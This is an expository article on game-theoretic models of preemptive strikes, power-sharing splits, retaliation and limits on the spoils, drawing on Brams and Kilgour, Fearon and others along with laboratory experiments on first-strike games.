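Model I is the case where g equals pq and fighting costs nothing. If the sum is 1 or less, some split can hold, but not necessarily the one the players have agreed on. For example, if Q has a 50% chance of success and a tenth of the business, it would still attack unless attacking cost it more than 0.435. Fearon also found that when attacking costs less than defending but does not improve the odds of victory, the range of workable splits shrinks without ever disappearing.

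Model I also assumes the players are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their expected share. The equal partners gain 0.045 on average by attacking, but they have a 21% chance of ending up with nothing. A partner for whom half the business was worth at least 59% as much as the whole would not attack.

Finally, nobody enforces the agreement. Fearon's gunslingers would be safe if they had an effective sheriff, and Powell argues that whenever fighting causes losses, there is some agreement that both sides prefer to fighting. But the two sides have no way to commit to it, and a side that bargains instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first.

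In Model I, though, the players may not need someone to enforce the peace. When they fire in turn, fighting destroys none of the prize, so their expected payoffs still add up to 1. Equal partners who are equally likely to get the first shot can each expect 0.5 from fighting, the same as from peace. They would both want enforcement only if shots were costly, if both could be ousted at once, or if they disliked risk.

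Brams and Kilgour also doubt that an agreement would be easy to enforce, since a player could break it secretly or ambiguously. Enforcement seems harder for factions in a civil war than for business partners, who can go to court or give an outside director a veto over any attempt to oust one of them. But it is even harder to believe that the factions can shoot at each other without loss.

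## How do damage and retaliation make holding fire worthwhile?

Fighting usually destroys some of what the players are fighting over. Partners who spend a year trying to oust each other may lose customers and staff, and factions in a civil war wreck the country that each hopes to rule. Brams and Kilgour add such losses in Model III. In *Stabilizing Power Sharing*, they also consider players who can shoot back after being hit.

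### A smaller income after every fight

Model III keeps the yearly income of 1 from Model II. If the players shoot and both survive, their income in every later year falls to a fraction s of its previous level. This surviving fraction is 1 if shooting does no harm and 0 if it destroys all later income. The loss begins in the following year, so the players discount it by r, as in Model II. Brams and Kilgour call R = r(1 − s) the discounted damage.

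Let m = (1 − p)(1 − q) again be the chance that both players survive a year of shooting. P then prefers peace to firing first every year if

a ≥ p + am(1 − R).

When R is 0, this is the condition from Model I, which P and Q could never both satisfy. When R is above 0, they can both satisfy it if they are poor enough shots. Equal partners who hit with probability 0.3 need an R of at least 0.18. A failed year of fighting must therefore cost them about 20% of their later income at r = 0.9, and about 37% at r = 0.5. If r is below 0.18, even total ruin would not deter them, because they value later income too little. Patience helps preserve peace here, unlike in Model II, because the damage lies in the future.

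An equal split keeps the peace over the widest range of accuracies. Brams and Kilgour suggest that this might persuade players who are unsure of p and q to renegotiate an unequal split. But even an equal split fails to keep the peace if either player hits more than half the time, however destructive the fighting is.

### One prize that shrinks

In *Stabilizing Power Sharing*, Brams and Kilgour replace the yearly income with a single prize paid at the end. The prize starts at 1, and each round of firing that eliminates nobody multiplies its value by a fraction s, so after two such rounds it is worth s². A shot that hits does no damage to the prize.

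Suppose the players fire in turn and P starts. P wins the whole prize with probability p. With probability m, both players miss and P faces the same situation again with a smaller prize. P's expected payoff V therefore satisfies V = p + msV, which gives

V = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)s).

Q's payoff from starting has the same form, with q on top. As before, a stable split exists only if the two payoffs from starting add up to 1 or less, which here simplifies to

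pq ≤ (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − s).

The left side is the extra pq from Model I, the win that both players counted as their own. The right side is the expected damage from the first round, which is the chance that both miss times the fraction that a failed round destroys. Peace is possible when the expected damage is at least as large as the double-counted win.

Solving for s gives s ≤ (1 − p − q)/((1 − p)(1 − q)), which no s can satisfy if p + q is above 1. When both players hit with probability 0.3, s can be at most 0.4/0.49, or about 0.82, so each failed round must destroy at least 18% of the prize. At that minimum, only an equal split is stable. If a failed round destroys half the prize, a split is stable when P's share is between about 0.40 and 0.60.

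The split has to reflect how well the players shoot. If P hits with probability 0.4 and Q with probability 0.1, damage of about 7% is enough to stabilize a split of 0.8 to 0.2. An equal split between them would require damage of about 63%, because P would give up a good chance of winning everything for only half.

Neither player will accept a share smaller than its own hit probability, because a first shot that hits wins the whole prize undamaged. In the earlier example, where P owned 0.9 of the business and Q hit half the time, Q would not accept 0.1, however great the damage.

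### Fearon's condition

In Fearon's model of war between states, peace similarly requires that the attacker's advantage not exceed the two sides' combined costs. Suppose state A wins 60% of the time if it attacks and 40% of the time if it defends, and war costs each state 15% of the value of what they are disputing. A will not attack if it already has at least 60% − 15% = 45% of the disputed value. State B also wins 60% of the time by attacking, so it needs 45% too, and any split that gives A between 45% and 55% is stable. If the attacker won 70% of the time, each state would need 55%, so no split would be stable.

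Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often rule out every settlement. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, but he found no sign that they thought one side would want to attack no matter what they agreed. They had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thought it more plausible that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of workable settlements and so makes other causes of war more dangerous.

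In Powell's model, the costs of war apply however the war ends, while in Brams and Kilgour's model only failed rounds do damage. Better aim therefore weakens the case for holding fire in two ways in their model, because it raises the gain from shooting first and makes a damaging failed round less likely. If every round of firing shrank the prize instead, including the round that produces a winner, a stable split would exist if each round destroyed at least pq/(1 + pq) of the prize. This condition has the same form as Powell's. The table shows the damage per round that equal partners need under each assumption.

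| Each player's hit probability | Only failed rounds do damage | Every round does damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 18% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 20% |
| 0.6 | No amount is enough | 26% |
| 0.9 | No amount is enough | 45% |

The rule that p + q cannot exceed 1 thus comes from the assumption that a winning shot does no damage. That assumption may be reasonable for a board vote that quickly ousts a partner, but it is much less reasonable for a civil war, which usually leaves the winner with a badly damaged country.

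### Damage reduces greed more than fear

So far, P has been deciding whether to attack a peaceful Q. If P instead expects Q to attack, it has to compare firing first with firing second. When Q starts, P's expected payoff is p(1 − q)/(1 − ms), which is always less than V, its payoff from firing first. The difference, P's first-strike advantage, is pq/(1 − ms). It shrinks as the damage grows but never falls below pq.

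The next table returns to equal partners who hit with probability 0.3, fire in turn and do damage only when both miss. The last column shows how likely the rival must be to attack before a player does better by attacking too, assuming each is equally likely to shoot first if both attack.

| Damage per failed round | Peace | Firing first | Firing second | Chance of attack that justifies attacking |
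|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 8% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 63% |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 82% |

With damage of 20%, peace is an equilibrium, but a player who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of an attack should attack. With damage of 50%, a player can be quite suspicious and still do better by holding fire. Peace is therefore not very secure between partners who only just satisfy Brams and Kilgour's condition.

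### Shooting back after a hit

In the simultaneous version of the model, both players fire at the same moment, or a player who is fatally hit can still shoot back. Brams and Kilgour mention dying people who kill their assailants, and a "doomsday machine" that lets one state destroy another while it is itself being destroyed.

P now wins a round only if it hits and Q misses, so its expected payoff from fighting is

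W = p(1 − q) / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)s).

(The 2007 preprint misprints the numerator as p(1 − p) where the formula first appears.)

In this version, a double hit wastes the whole prize, so the two players' payoffs from fighting always add up to less than 1. Some split is therefore always stable, even if failed rounds do no damage.

Suppose both players hit with probability 0.6. If they fire in turn, each expects at least 0.6 from starting, so no split can satisfy both. If they fire simultaneously, each expects at most about 0.29, and equal shares are stable at any s. Better aim widens the range of stable splits when fire is simultaneous. With no damage, P's share has to be between 0.47 and 0.53 if both players hit with probability 0.1, but it can be between 0.09 and 0.91 if they hit with probability 0.9.

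Return fire also removes the fear of being attacked first, which damage alone does not remove. P gets W whether it fires first or second, so it has no reason to hurry even if it is sure that Q will attack.

Equal shares may not deter an attack, though, if one player is a much better shot. Brams and Kilgour wrongly claim in a footnote to their first paper that simultaneous fire will always deter players who share equally. If P hits with probability 0.6 and Q with probability 0.2, and rounds in which both miss do no damage, P expects about 0.71 of the prize from fighting and would attack rather than keep half.

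A more serious difficulty is that a player who has already lost gets 0 whether or not it shoots back, so an attacker may doubt that it will retaliate. A doomsday machine removes this doubt by making retaliation automatic, but Brams and Kilgour concede that the superpowers' versions were not certain to work.

How reliable does it have to be? We can extend their formulas by supposing that a player who takes a fatal hit gets to shoot back with probability k. P's payoff from firing first becomes p(1 − kq)/(1 − ms), and a stable split exists if

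(1 − 2k)pq ≤ (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − s).

Setting k to 0 gives the condition for firing in turn, and setting it to 1 gives the condition for simultaneous fire. If retaliation has at least an even chance (k is one half or more), the left side is zero or negative and some peaceful split is stable, however accurate the players are and however little damage they do. Each player still has reason to fear the other's first shot, because firing first has some advantage until retaliation is certain.

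The historical evidence for this is only suggestive. Brams and Kilgour ask why the superpowers signed more and more arms-control agreements from the 1960s on, even as their missiles became more accurate. If the players fired in turn, better accuracy should have made peace harder to keep. They point to fears of a nuclear winter, satellites that could detect cheating and submarines that could survive a first strike. Any of these could explain the agreements, so we cannot tell from the episode which mattered most. They also suggest that duelling may have died out partly because better pistols made it more likely that both men would be killed or wounded, though they give more weight to moral repugnance.

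Damage and retaliation also require a target. Brams and Kilgour argue that terrorists are hard to deter because they are difficult to find and have little that a government can destroy. A heavy-handed response may alienate the public and hurt the government more. They recommend cutting off the terrorists' money and other support instead, which they admit is hard to do.

### When aggression provokes aggression

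Players in these duels cannot give in, but states often can. If a rival sends troops into a disputed valley, a government may decide that the valley isn't worth a war. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) analyses two states that share a territory and can each make an irrevocable demand for more. If only one does, the other concedes or fights, and the state that moved first may be more likely to win the fight. If both do, they fight without a first-mover advantage. Each state knows its own cost of making a demand but not its rival's.

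When the first-mover advantage is large and conflict does little damage, a state that expects aggression becomes more aggressive itself. Economists call the two sides' actions strategic complements. Otherwise, a state that expects aggression becomes more cautious, and the actions are strategic substitutes. The game of chicken is an example, because a driver who is sure the other won't swerve is better off swerving.

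A large first-mover advantage makes being caught unprepared worse, which gives a state that expects aggression a reason to act. But it also makes surprising a peaceful rival more rewarding. Baliga and Sjöström assume that losing land hurts more than gaining the same amount helps, so the first effect outweighs the second if the advantage is large enough.

Suppose each state starts with half the territory and values territory at the square root of its share, so all of it is worth 1 and half about 0.71. If conflict causes each side 0.1 in damage, expecting aggression makes a state more aggressive only if the first mover wins at least about 79% of conflicts. If the damage is more than about 0.21, expecting aggression never has this effect.

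Baliga and Sjöström argue that confidence-building diplomacy can help when actions are strategic complements, but that looking weak is dangerous when they are strategic substitutes. A powerful missile defence could turn substitutes into complements by making conflict much less damaging.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, more damage can also make conflict more likely. Suppose the first mover wins 60% of conflicts and the other assumptions stay the same. If conflict costs each side 0.1, a state can demand 91% of the territory and its rival will concede rather than fight. At a cost of 0.2 it can demand 96%, and at 0.4 it can demand everything. Until the state can demand everything, a higher cost makes demands more tempting and conflict more likely. After that, the rival has nothing more to concede, and a higher cost makes conflict less likely. Baliga and Sjöström think this may explain why the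 Cold War saw so many provocations, such as Khrushchev's support for the Cuban revolution.

This result applies to attackers who hope the victim will give in. Baliga and Sjöström note that if surprise attacks automatically led to conflict, a high cost and a large first-mover advantage could together make the actions strategic complements. The duel between P and Q is closer to that case, since a shot leaves no time to concede.

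It is also unclear how far fear alone can drive states to attack. Fearon thought it farfetched that two states that both preferred peace would fail to achieve it, since they could simply talk. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström describe how uncertainty about motives can lead such states to fight. Suppose there is a small chance that the rival will attack whatever happens. Peaceful states with relatively little to lose by attacking then attack out of fear. This gives states with somewhat more to lose a reason to attack as well, and under some assumptions everyone ends up attacking. Talking or costly signals of good intent may help, but in general only a binding treaty rules this out. However, the process requires a first-strike advantage, which reliable retaliation removes.

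### Launch on warning

A state can ensure that it can retaliate by launching its missiles as soon as its sensors detect an attack, a policy called launch on warning, or by keeping some where a first strike cannot destroy them. Brams and Kilgour argue that both strengthened deterrence during the Cold War. They say that a hair trigger helps "despite the risks of accidental firing", and that launch on warning helps if intelligence and surveillance are good.

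Their model has no accidents, so we cannot use it to judge whether the benefit is worth the risk. Baliga and Sjöström point out that when a fast response is crucial, there is no time to resolve misunderstandings, so a false alarm could start a war. Schelling's spiral of ever more sensitive warning systems would make false alarms more common.

As a rough illustration, suppose that both players hit with probability 0.6, each failed round destroys half the prize, and the players must keep the peace for some years before they can divide the prize equally. Without assured retaliation, they race to shoot first, and each can expect about 0.46 of the original prize. Launch on warning lets them keep the peace and get 0.5 each, unless a false alarm starts a fight, in which case each can expect only 0.26. Launch on warning therefore leaves them worse off than the race if the chance of such a fight before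 they divide the prize is above about 18%. At a risk of 1% a year, the chance reaches that level in 20 years.

These figures cover only the two players, and a player who dies in a nuclear war gets the same payoff as a partner who loses a board vote. The figures can therefore illustrate the trade-off, but they can't show whether holding fire is worthwhile with real weapons.

Missiles on hidden submarines offer the same deterrence as launch on warning, with less risk. An attacker's expected payoff depends on whether the victim shoots back, not how quickly, so a government whose submarines can survive an attack has time to find out whether a warning is real. Launch on warning adds much to deterrence only when a first strike could destroy most of a state's weapons.

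## Does limiting what the winner takes remove the reason to strike?

The damage a fight would cause discourages the partners P and Q from starting one. Reducing the winner's reward might also discourage them. They could agree to a partial transfer, in which whoever ousts the other takes only a fraction τ of the loser's share. But this usually also limits how much an attacker can lose.

### A smaller prize and a smaller risk

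The formulas in this subsection are the author's own and extend Brams and Kilgour's Model I, the one-shot duel with return fire. A player who is hit cannot retaliate, and nobody can take what the loser keeps. The players are risk-neutral, and for now fighting itself does not reduce their payoffs.

If P fires first and hits, which happens with probability p, P gains τ(1 − a). If P misses and Q's reply hits, which happens with probability (1 − p)q, P loses τa. Compared with peace, P's expected gain from striking first is therefore

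τ[p(1 − a) − (1 − p)qa].

Since τ multiplies the whole bracket, it changes the size of the gain but not its sign. If both partners hit with probability 0.3, P gains 0.045 by attacking when the winner takes everything, 0.0225 when τ is 0.5 and 0.0045 when τ is 0.1. Q's gain has the same form, and the two gains add up to τpq, so at least one player gains by attacking whenever τ is above 0. Making the transfer partial is therefore not enough to remove the incentive to attack, much as adding a second prize is not enough to delay the shot in a timing duel.

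Limiting what the winner takes does help if whoever strikes first pays a fixed cost c. P then gains by attacking a peaceful Q only if τ is larger than c divided by the bracket. If c is 0.02, the threshold is 0.02/0.045, or about 0.44. Equal partners who would have to spend 2% of the business on lawyers would not strike first as long as the winner could take no more than 44% of the loser's shares.

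Removing the incentive to strike out of fear requires a tighter limit on what the winner takes. P's first-strike advantage is τpq, or 0.09τ here, which is twice the gain from attacking a peaceful partner. If P is sure that Q is about to attack, P still does better by striking first unless τ is below about 0.22.

Unequal partners need a tighter limit too. In the earlier example, P owned 0.9 of the business and hit with probability 0.3, while Q hit with probability 0.5. Q's bracket is 0.435, so a cost of 0.02 stops Q from striking only if τ is below about 0.05.

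### When a smaller loss invites an attack

A limit can have the opposite effect on a player who dislikes risk. Economists often represent such a player with logarithmic utility, which means that the same percentage change in wealth matters equally however rich the player is. Doubling the player's wealth is then as good as halving it is bad, and losing everything is infinitely bad.

Keep the other assumptions, including free attacks, and suppose that both partners have logarithmic utility and equal shares. By the author's calculation, P gains by attacking if

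p ln(1 + τ) + (1 − p)q ln(1 − τ) > 0.

With hit probabilities of 0.3, P will attack if τ, the fraction of the loser's share that the winner takes, is below about 0.35, but not if it is above that. Under winner-take-all, attacking gives P a 21% chance of ending up with nothing, and no possible gain makes up for that. If τ is 0.2, P's share can fall only from 0.5 to 0.4, and P will accept that risk for a 30% chance of 0.6.

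The last column of this table gives the certain change in P's share that P would like or dislike as much as attacking.

| Fraction the winner takes (τ) | Risk-neutral partner's gain from attacking | Equivalent certain change with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.009 | +0.004 |
| 0.35 | 0.016 | about 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | −0.012 |
| 0.9 | 0.041 | −0.126 |
| 1 | 0.045 | −0.5 |

A tight limit also makes this player quicker to attack out of fear. Assume again that each partner is equally likely to shoot first if both attack. When τ is 0.9, P should attack only if it thinks the chance that Q will attack is above about 69%. When τ is 0.5, about 33% is enough. The lower limit reduces P's first-strike advantage, but it reduces the risk P takes in attacking by even more.

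However, attacking is never worth more than about 0.004 of the business to these partners, so the cost of 0.02 from the earlier example would stop them at any τ. The reversal matters more when the partners are good shots. If both hit with probability 0.6, they attack whenever τ is below about 0.75, and an attack can be worth as much as 0.04 of the business.

### Countries that take part of each other's wealth

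Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, study countries whose leaders may gain more from a war, or risk less, than the country as a whole. War costs each country a fraction C of its own wealth, win or lose, and the winner also gains a fraction G of the loser's wealth. G therefore does the same job as τ. Suppose a country with wealth w faces a rival with wealth v and would win with probability p. Its leader wants war if

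BpGv > [C + (1 − p)G]w.

The left side is the expected gain, and the right side is the expected loss. B is the leader's "political bias", his share of the spoils divided by his share of the wealth at risk. It is 1 for a leader who weighs gains and losses as the country would, and higher for a general who expects to keep much of the spoils.

Dividing both sides by G shows that only the ratio C/G matters, so halving the spoils has the same effect as doubling the cost of war. As with P and Q, the usefulness of a limit depends on the cost of war, and a limit achieves nothing if that cost falls in the same proportion as the spoils.

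When two countries are equally rich and equally likely to win, a leader attacks only if his bias is above 1 + 2C/G, where C is the share of a country's wealth that war costs and G is the share of the loser's wealth that the winner gains. If war costs 10% of a country's wealth, the threshold is 1.5 when the winner gains 40% of the loser's wealth and 3 when it gains 10%. An unbiased leader never attacks an equally matched country, even if there is no limit on the spoils.

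P and Q are less peaceful because the attacker in their duel gets the first shot. In Jackson and Morelli's model, the chance of winning does not depend on who attacks. If both leaders are unbiased, the two countries' expected gains add up to less than zero, so at most one of them wants war, and it may well be the poorer one. If each side has an even chance of winning whatever its wealth, and war costs each side 10% of its wealth, an unbiased leader will attack a neighbour more than 1.5 times as rich when the winner takes 40% of the loser's wealth. When the winner takes 10%, the neighbour has to be more than three times as rich.

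Citizens could undo a limit by choosing a more aggressive leader. Jackson and Morelli give an example in which two countries each have wealth of 100, war costs 10%, and one country can pay the other to keep the peace under a binding treaty. The country that chooses its leader first does best with a leader whose bias is 2 if the winner would gain 60% of the loser's wealth, and 3 if the winner would gain only 40%. Either way, it collects a payment of 10 from its neighbour. If the limit is uncertain, and citizens choose a leader with a bias of 3 but the winner can in fact gain 60%, the neighbour will not pay enough to satisfy that leader, and the countries go to war.

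### A defender with less to lose

Unlike a duelist, whose hit probability is fixed, a country can decide how hard to fight. *Peace agreements without commitment* (Beviá and Corchón, 2009) models a rich country and a poor one that choose their war efforts after either has declared war, and it rules out surprise attacks. In the basic case, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. A fraction k of all effort is lost, and the winner takes everything else that both countries own.

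The rich country never wants war in this case. The poor country attacks if its share of the two countries' combined resources is below k/(1 + k)², which is about 14% when k is 0.2 and 25% when k is 1. The more wasteful war is, the readier the poor country is to start one. *War Over an Internal Prize. Conditions for Peace*, a set of lecture notes on the model, explains that a higher k leads the rich country to commit less to the war, which improves the poor country's chance of winning.

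A limit on the spoils has a similar effect, because the rich country has less to lose and so defends itself less vigorously. The author extended the basic case by letting the winner take only a fraction τ of what the loser has left after the war. As long as τ is at least as large as k, the poor country attacks if its share of the resources is below

τk/(τ + k)².

When τ is 1, this is Beviá and Corchón's condition. As τ falls towards k, the threshold rises to 25% and stays there for any lower τ. A tighter limit can therefore cause a war that winner-take-all would have prevented.

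Suppose the poor country has 15% of the resources and k is 0.2. Under winner-take-all, the rich country commits 72% of the combined resources to a war. The poor country would win about 17% of the time and end up with 14.3% on average, so it keeps the peace. If τ is 0.5, the rich country commits only 46%. The poor country would then win about 24% of the time and end up with 16.7% on average, so it attacks.

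Here too, the poor country can never expect to gain more than 2% of the combined resources, whatever the limit, so a modest fixed cost of declaring war would restore peace. The result also requires the rich country to relax its defence because it has less at stake, which it might not do if it had to arm long before it knew what the winner could take.

### When the winner gains nothing

A limit works much better if it reduces the gain from winning without reducing the loss from being beaten. For example, P and Q could agree that an ousted partner loses the whole holding, but that the winner gets only a fraction τ of it and a charity gets the rest. By the author's calculation, equal partners with the same hit probability p then have no greedy reason to attack if τ is at most 1 − p. If p = 0.3, giving the charity 30% of the loser's holding is enough, even if attacking is free.

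Even if the loser's whole share went to the charity, the fear of being ousted would still be a reason to strike first. With equal shares and hit probabilities of 0.3, P's first-strike advantage would be 0.045, because P can protect its own half by ousting Q first.

*On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* deals with the repeated version of this extreme case. In every turn, both players decide simultaneously whether to shoot. A player earns 1 for every turn it stays alive and nothing for killing the other.

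If Q will never shoot, P gains nothing by killing Q, so greed gives P no reason to shoot. But if Q shoots every turn, P needs to shoot back to survive. When next turn's income is worth 0.9 of this turn's (r = 0.9) and both players hit with probability 0.3, the paper's formulas imply that P expects 52% of its peacetime income by shooting every turn and only 27% by holding fire.

The game therefore has two equilibria in which the players ignore what has happened before. In one, neither player ever shoots, and in the other, both always shoot. Both players are better off in the first. Both equilibria exist regardless of how much the players care about the future.

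The players can also respond to each other's past behaviour, for example by threatening to shoot forever once anybody fires. This threat can keep the peace at any value of r. In other equilibria, players who are patient enough can shoot for a fixed number of turns and then stop for good. They take these shots because skipping one would set off an endless fight. For some values of r and the hit probabilities, the players can also shoot at regular intervals with peace in between.

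The duelists cannot keep the peace until a known date and then fight, because each would want to start one turn early. A truce breaks down in a timing duel for much the same reason.

A player who faces someone who will never shoot is exactly indifferent between shooting and holding fire, so even a tiny reward for killing would make shooting the better choice. Peace can withstand a much larger reward when it is backed by the threat of endless retaliation. If a player collects the reward only by surviving the turn, then with r = 0.9 and hit probabilities of 0.3, the threat keeps the peace unless a kill is worth more than about 6.3 turns of income, or 63% of the value of everything the victim could have expected to earn.

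According to *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel*, even when killing earns a reward, players who are patient enough can do better under peace than under constant shooting. This doesn't show that peace will last, since a player may do best by attacking an opponent who is holding fire.

### The loser who survives

The analysis so far assumes that the loser of a fight keeps whatever a partial transfer leaves it. In practice, the winner may attack again. If Q loses 40% of what it still has in each defeat, it will have lost 78% of its original share after three defeats. Limiting what the winner takes in each fight therefore limits the total loss only if the limit also stops the winner from attacking again.

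*A Theory of Power Wars* (Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari, 2019) models two groups that can fight twice. Each group's political power determines its share of the income in peacetime, and its military power determines its chance of winning a war. The winner of the first war takes that period's income and gains some political and military power, but the loser survives. Herrera and colleagues find that the main cause of war is a mismatch between the two kinds of power. Players who look ahead are usually more aggressive, since a victory now improves their position later.

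Suppose group A has half the military power but only 20% of the political power. Considering only the current period, A gains by fighting if war costs less than 30% of that period's income. A parameter in the model determines how much power a war shifts. At a middling value of 0.5, a victory raises A's military share to 75% but its political share to only 30%. A would then fight at any cost below 45%, so in this example winning a limited war makes A more willing to start another.

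The loser may also be able to take revenge. Suppose an equal partner who has been hit can still fire back half the time, with the usual hit probability of 0.3, and a successful shot takes the fraction τ of the attacker's original share. By the author's calculation, this halves the gain from attacking. If the first strike costs 0.02, it is now worthwhile only when τ is above about 0.89, compared with 0.44 when a partner who was hit could not fire back.

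A limit on what the winner takes may keep the peace mainly by leaving the loser strong enough to hit back, rather than by making the prize smaller. But the loser's remaining strength also gives a winner who fears revenge a reason to ignore the limit and destroy the loser.

### Who enforces the limit?

A limit on what the winner takes has to be enforced, and an attacker will consider the chance that it won't be. Suppose equal partners agree on a τ of 0.2, but the winner takes everything if nobody enforces the agreement. With hit probabilities of 0.3 and a cost of 0.02, the limit removes greed only if the partners expect it to hold at least 69% of the time. Removing fear as well requires about 97%. These figures assume risk-neutral partners. A partner with logarithmic utility would never attack if there were any chance of losing everything, so an unreliable limit could deter that partner better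 than a reliable one.

Jackson and Morelli suggest that international organisations might enforce an agreement between countries, or that a country might honour it to protect its reputation. They discuss payments made before a war, but a limit on what the winner takes needs similar backing. Without such backing, even a generous payment can fail to prevent a war because it makes the recipient stronger. In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100. A payment of 8 prevents a war, but a payment of 10 does not, because it raises the recipient's chance of winning from about one half to three quarters.

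A payment in advance can sometimes work without an enforcer, because it leaves the recipient with more to lose and less to win. In Beviá and Corchón's basic case, the rich country can always prevent war this way unless it is more than about 33 times as rich as the poor one. But if war wastes almost nothing and the odds of winning are not proportional to effort, they find that one side attacks and no payment stops it. The poor country attacks when effort has little influence on who wins, and the rich country attacks when effort has a great deal of influence.

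The historical record is mixed. Beviá and Corchón mention that the Persians kept a five-year truce with the Byzantine emperor Justinian in return for 5,000 pounds of gold, but an "everlasting" peace between the two empires lasted ten years.

Business partners have the easier option of putting 80% of each holding into a trust that no board vote can reach, so the winner never controls the part it is supposed to leave alone. An equivalent for countries is harder to think of, since a victorious army may already occupy the land it has promised to give back.

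## Do people and language models strike first in experiments?

The formulas so far describe players who calculate their expected payoffs and act on them. Experimenters have tested people, and more recently language models, in similar games. In some of these games, a strike brings the attacker safety but no money, so greed cannot explain it. In others, the winner takes what the loser has.

### Striking with nothing to win

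In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) introduced a "first-strike game" in which two players build up earnings over many rounds. In any round, a player can deactivate the other, who loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on and can no longer strike. The attacker gets none of the money the victim loses.

A player might still strike out of spite, or because the other player might be spiteful. Trust might hold both players back. Abbink and de Haan ran four versions of the game to tell these motives apart. They found no pure spite, but players strongly feared it, and mutual trust could reduce hostility considerably. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) report in *Arms Races and Conflict* that this fear led up to 80% of players to strike.

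Much of the danger therefore came from mistaken beliefs about how likely the other player was to attack. Schelling's players keep the peace when they know that the chance of an irrational attack is small. Abbink and de Haan's players had to guess that chance, and many seem to have guessed much too high. This counts against Fearon's view that two sides who both prefer peace would very likely achieve it, although he was thinking of states that can talk to each other.

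Fear seems to lead some people to strike first even in a game that lasts only one round. In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic showed two strangers a red button on each of their screens and gave them a limited time to push it. If neither does, both get the highest possible payoff. A player who pushes it pays a cost, while the other pays a higher cost and can no longer push. Simunovic reports that a significant share of players pushed the button, even though neither player had anything to gain from pushing or a good reason to expect an attack.

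People often treat members of their own group better, so Simunovic also divided players into two groups that had no history or meaning. Players attacked members of their own group as often as members of the other. The presence of someone who could harm them seems to have been enough to prompt attacks, regardless of that person's group.

### Rockets, retaliation and trade

In the first-strike game, a victim cannot retaliate. In their arms-race experiment, Abbink, Dong and Huang made retaliation depend on how well armed the players were. They recruited 228 undergraduates at Monash University in Australia and paired them for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery, could buy one "rocket" for AU$1 and could strike for AU$1.50. The last round allowed only strikes.

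When the player with more rockets struck, the other lost all their lottery earnings, 90% of their future earnings and the ability to strike. If the players had the same number of rockets and either struck, both suffered these losses. A player who struck with fewer rockets harmed only themselves.

If both players care only about money, neither should ever strike or buy a rocket. Nobody gains by striking in round 13, so nobody needs a rocket in round 12, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In a timing duel, looking ahead to the last moment destroys the peace. Here it ought to remove the fear. But it did not, as the results show:

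| Treatment | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average spending on rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: players see each other's rockets | 29 | 13 (45%) | AU$7.22 |
| Hidden: players see only their own rockets | 29 | 3 (10%) | AU$7.60 |
| Asymmetry: one player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 21 (70%) | AU$2.43 |
| Trade: Asymmetry plus a chance to bargain | 26 | 7 (27%) | AU$3.27 |

In the base treatment, 12 pairs bought rockets in every round and so stayed level, and none of them struck. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike, nine of them as soon as the lead appeared. This fits the earlier result that reliable retaliation prevents strikes even when attacks are sure to succeed. Peace was expensive, though, since players in pairs without a strike spent an average of AU$10.38 each on rockets.

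Fear may not fully explain the strikes. A player who is one rocket ahead is certain to stay ahead by buying one every round, but this costs AU$1 a round, while a strike costs AU$1.50 once. Striking early is therefore the cheaper way to stay safe if a player expects the other to keep arming, and Abbink and colleagues acknowledge this motive. Three of the 13 strikes in the base treatment came in the last round, when the attacker faced no further threat and had no more rockets to buy. Those strikes look like spite, although Abbink and de Haan did not find pure spite.

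Hiding the rockets reduced strikes sharply. In 16 of the pairs with hidden rockets, one player was ahead at some point, but none of those players used their advantage, presumably because they didn't know they had it. All three strikes in this treatment hit both players, and one of the attackers later said it had been a mistake. An attacker who doesn't know whether the victim will be able to hit back may be deterred almost as well as one who knows it will. But secrecy didn't save money, because players bought about as many rockets as before.

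In the asymmetry treatment, nine of the favoured players struck in the first round and another eight struck later. In four other pairs, the player who started behind got ahead and struck. The size of the lead seems to have mattered. Of the 21 strikes, 15 came when the players were only half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. With a gap of half a rocket, a player who skips one purchase can be overtaken before they can respond. With a larger gap, they have time to see what the other is doing. However, a larger gap takes at least a round to build, so the pairs that fought immediately never had the chance. Some of the pattern may reflect which pairs were peaceful to begin with.

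The trade treatment gave the players something to lose by fighting. In every round, they had 60 seconds to divide AU$7. If their demands totaled AU$7 or less, each got what they asked for. Otherwise, each got their lottery earnings. A strike permanently ended the bargaining. An equal split paid each player AU$3.50, which was AU$0.10 to AU$1.80 more than the lottery, so a player who attacked early gave up this extra income for most of the game. Strikes fell from 70% of pairs to 27%. In the peaceful pairs, 89% of bargains ended with both players asking for exactly half, and players with more rockets did not clearly get better deals.

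This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the damage in Brams and Kilgour's third model. Fighting destroyed future income that the players could have shared, and they fought less. But bargaining also let the players show each other goodwill every round, so the lost income may not explain the whole drop in fighting.

### Fighting for the whole prize

In the games so far, attackers had little to gain except safety. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) instead gave the winner everything and removed the fear of attack by letting only one player start a fight.

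The main treatments involved 230 students in Nanjing, who played 20 rounds with changing partners. In each round, a "rising" player and a "declining" player divide 10 tokens in the first stage and another 10 in the second. The rising player makes an offer at each stage, and the declining player accepts it or fights. A fight at either stage cancels all offers, costs each player 5 tokens and gives the winner the full 20. The declining player wins 80% of fights at the first stage but only 30% at the second.

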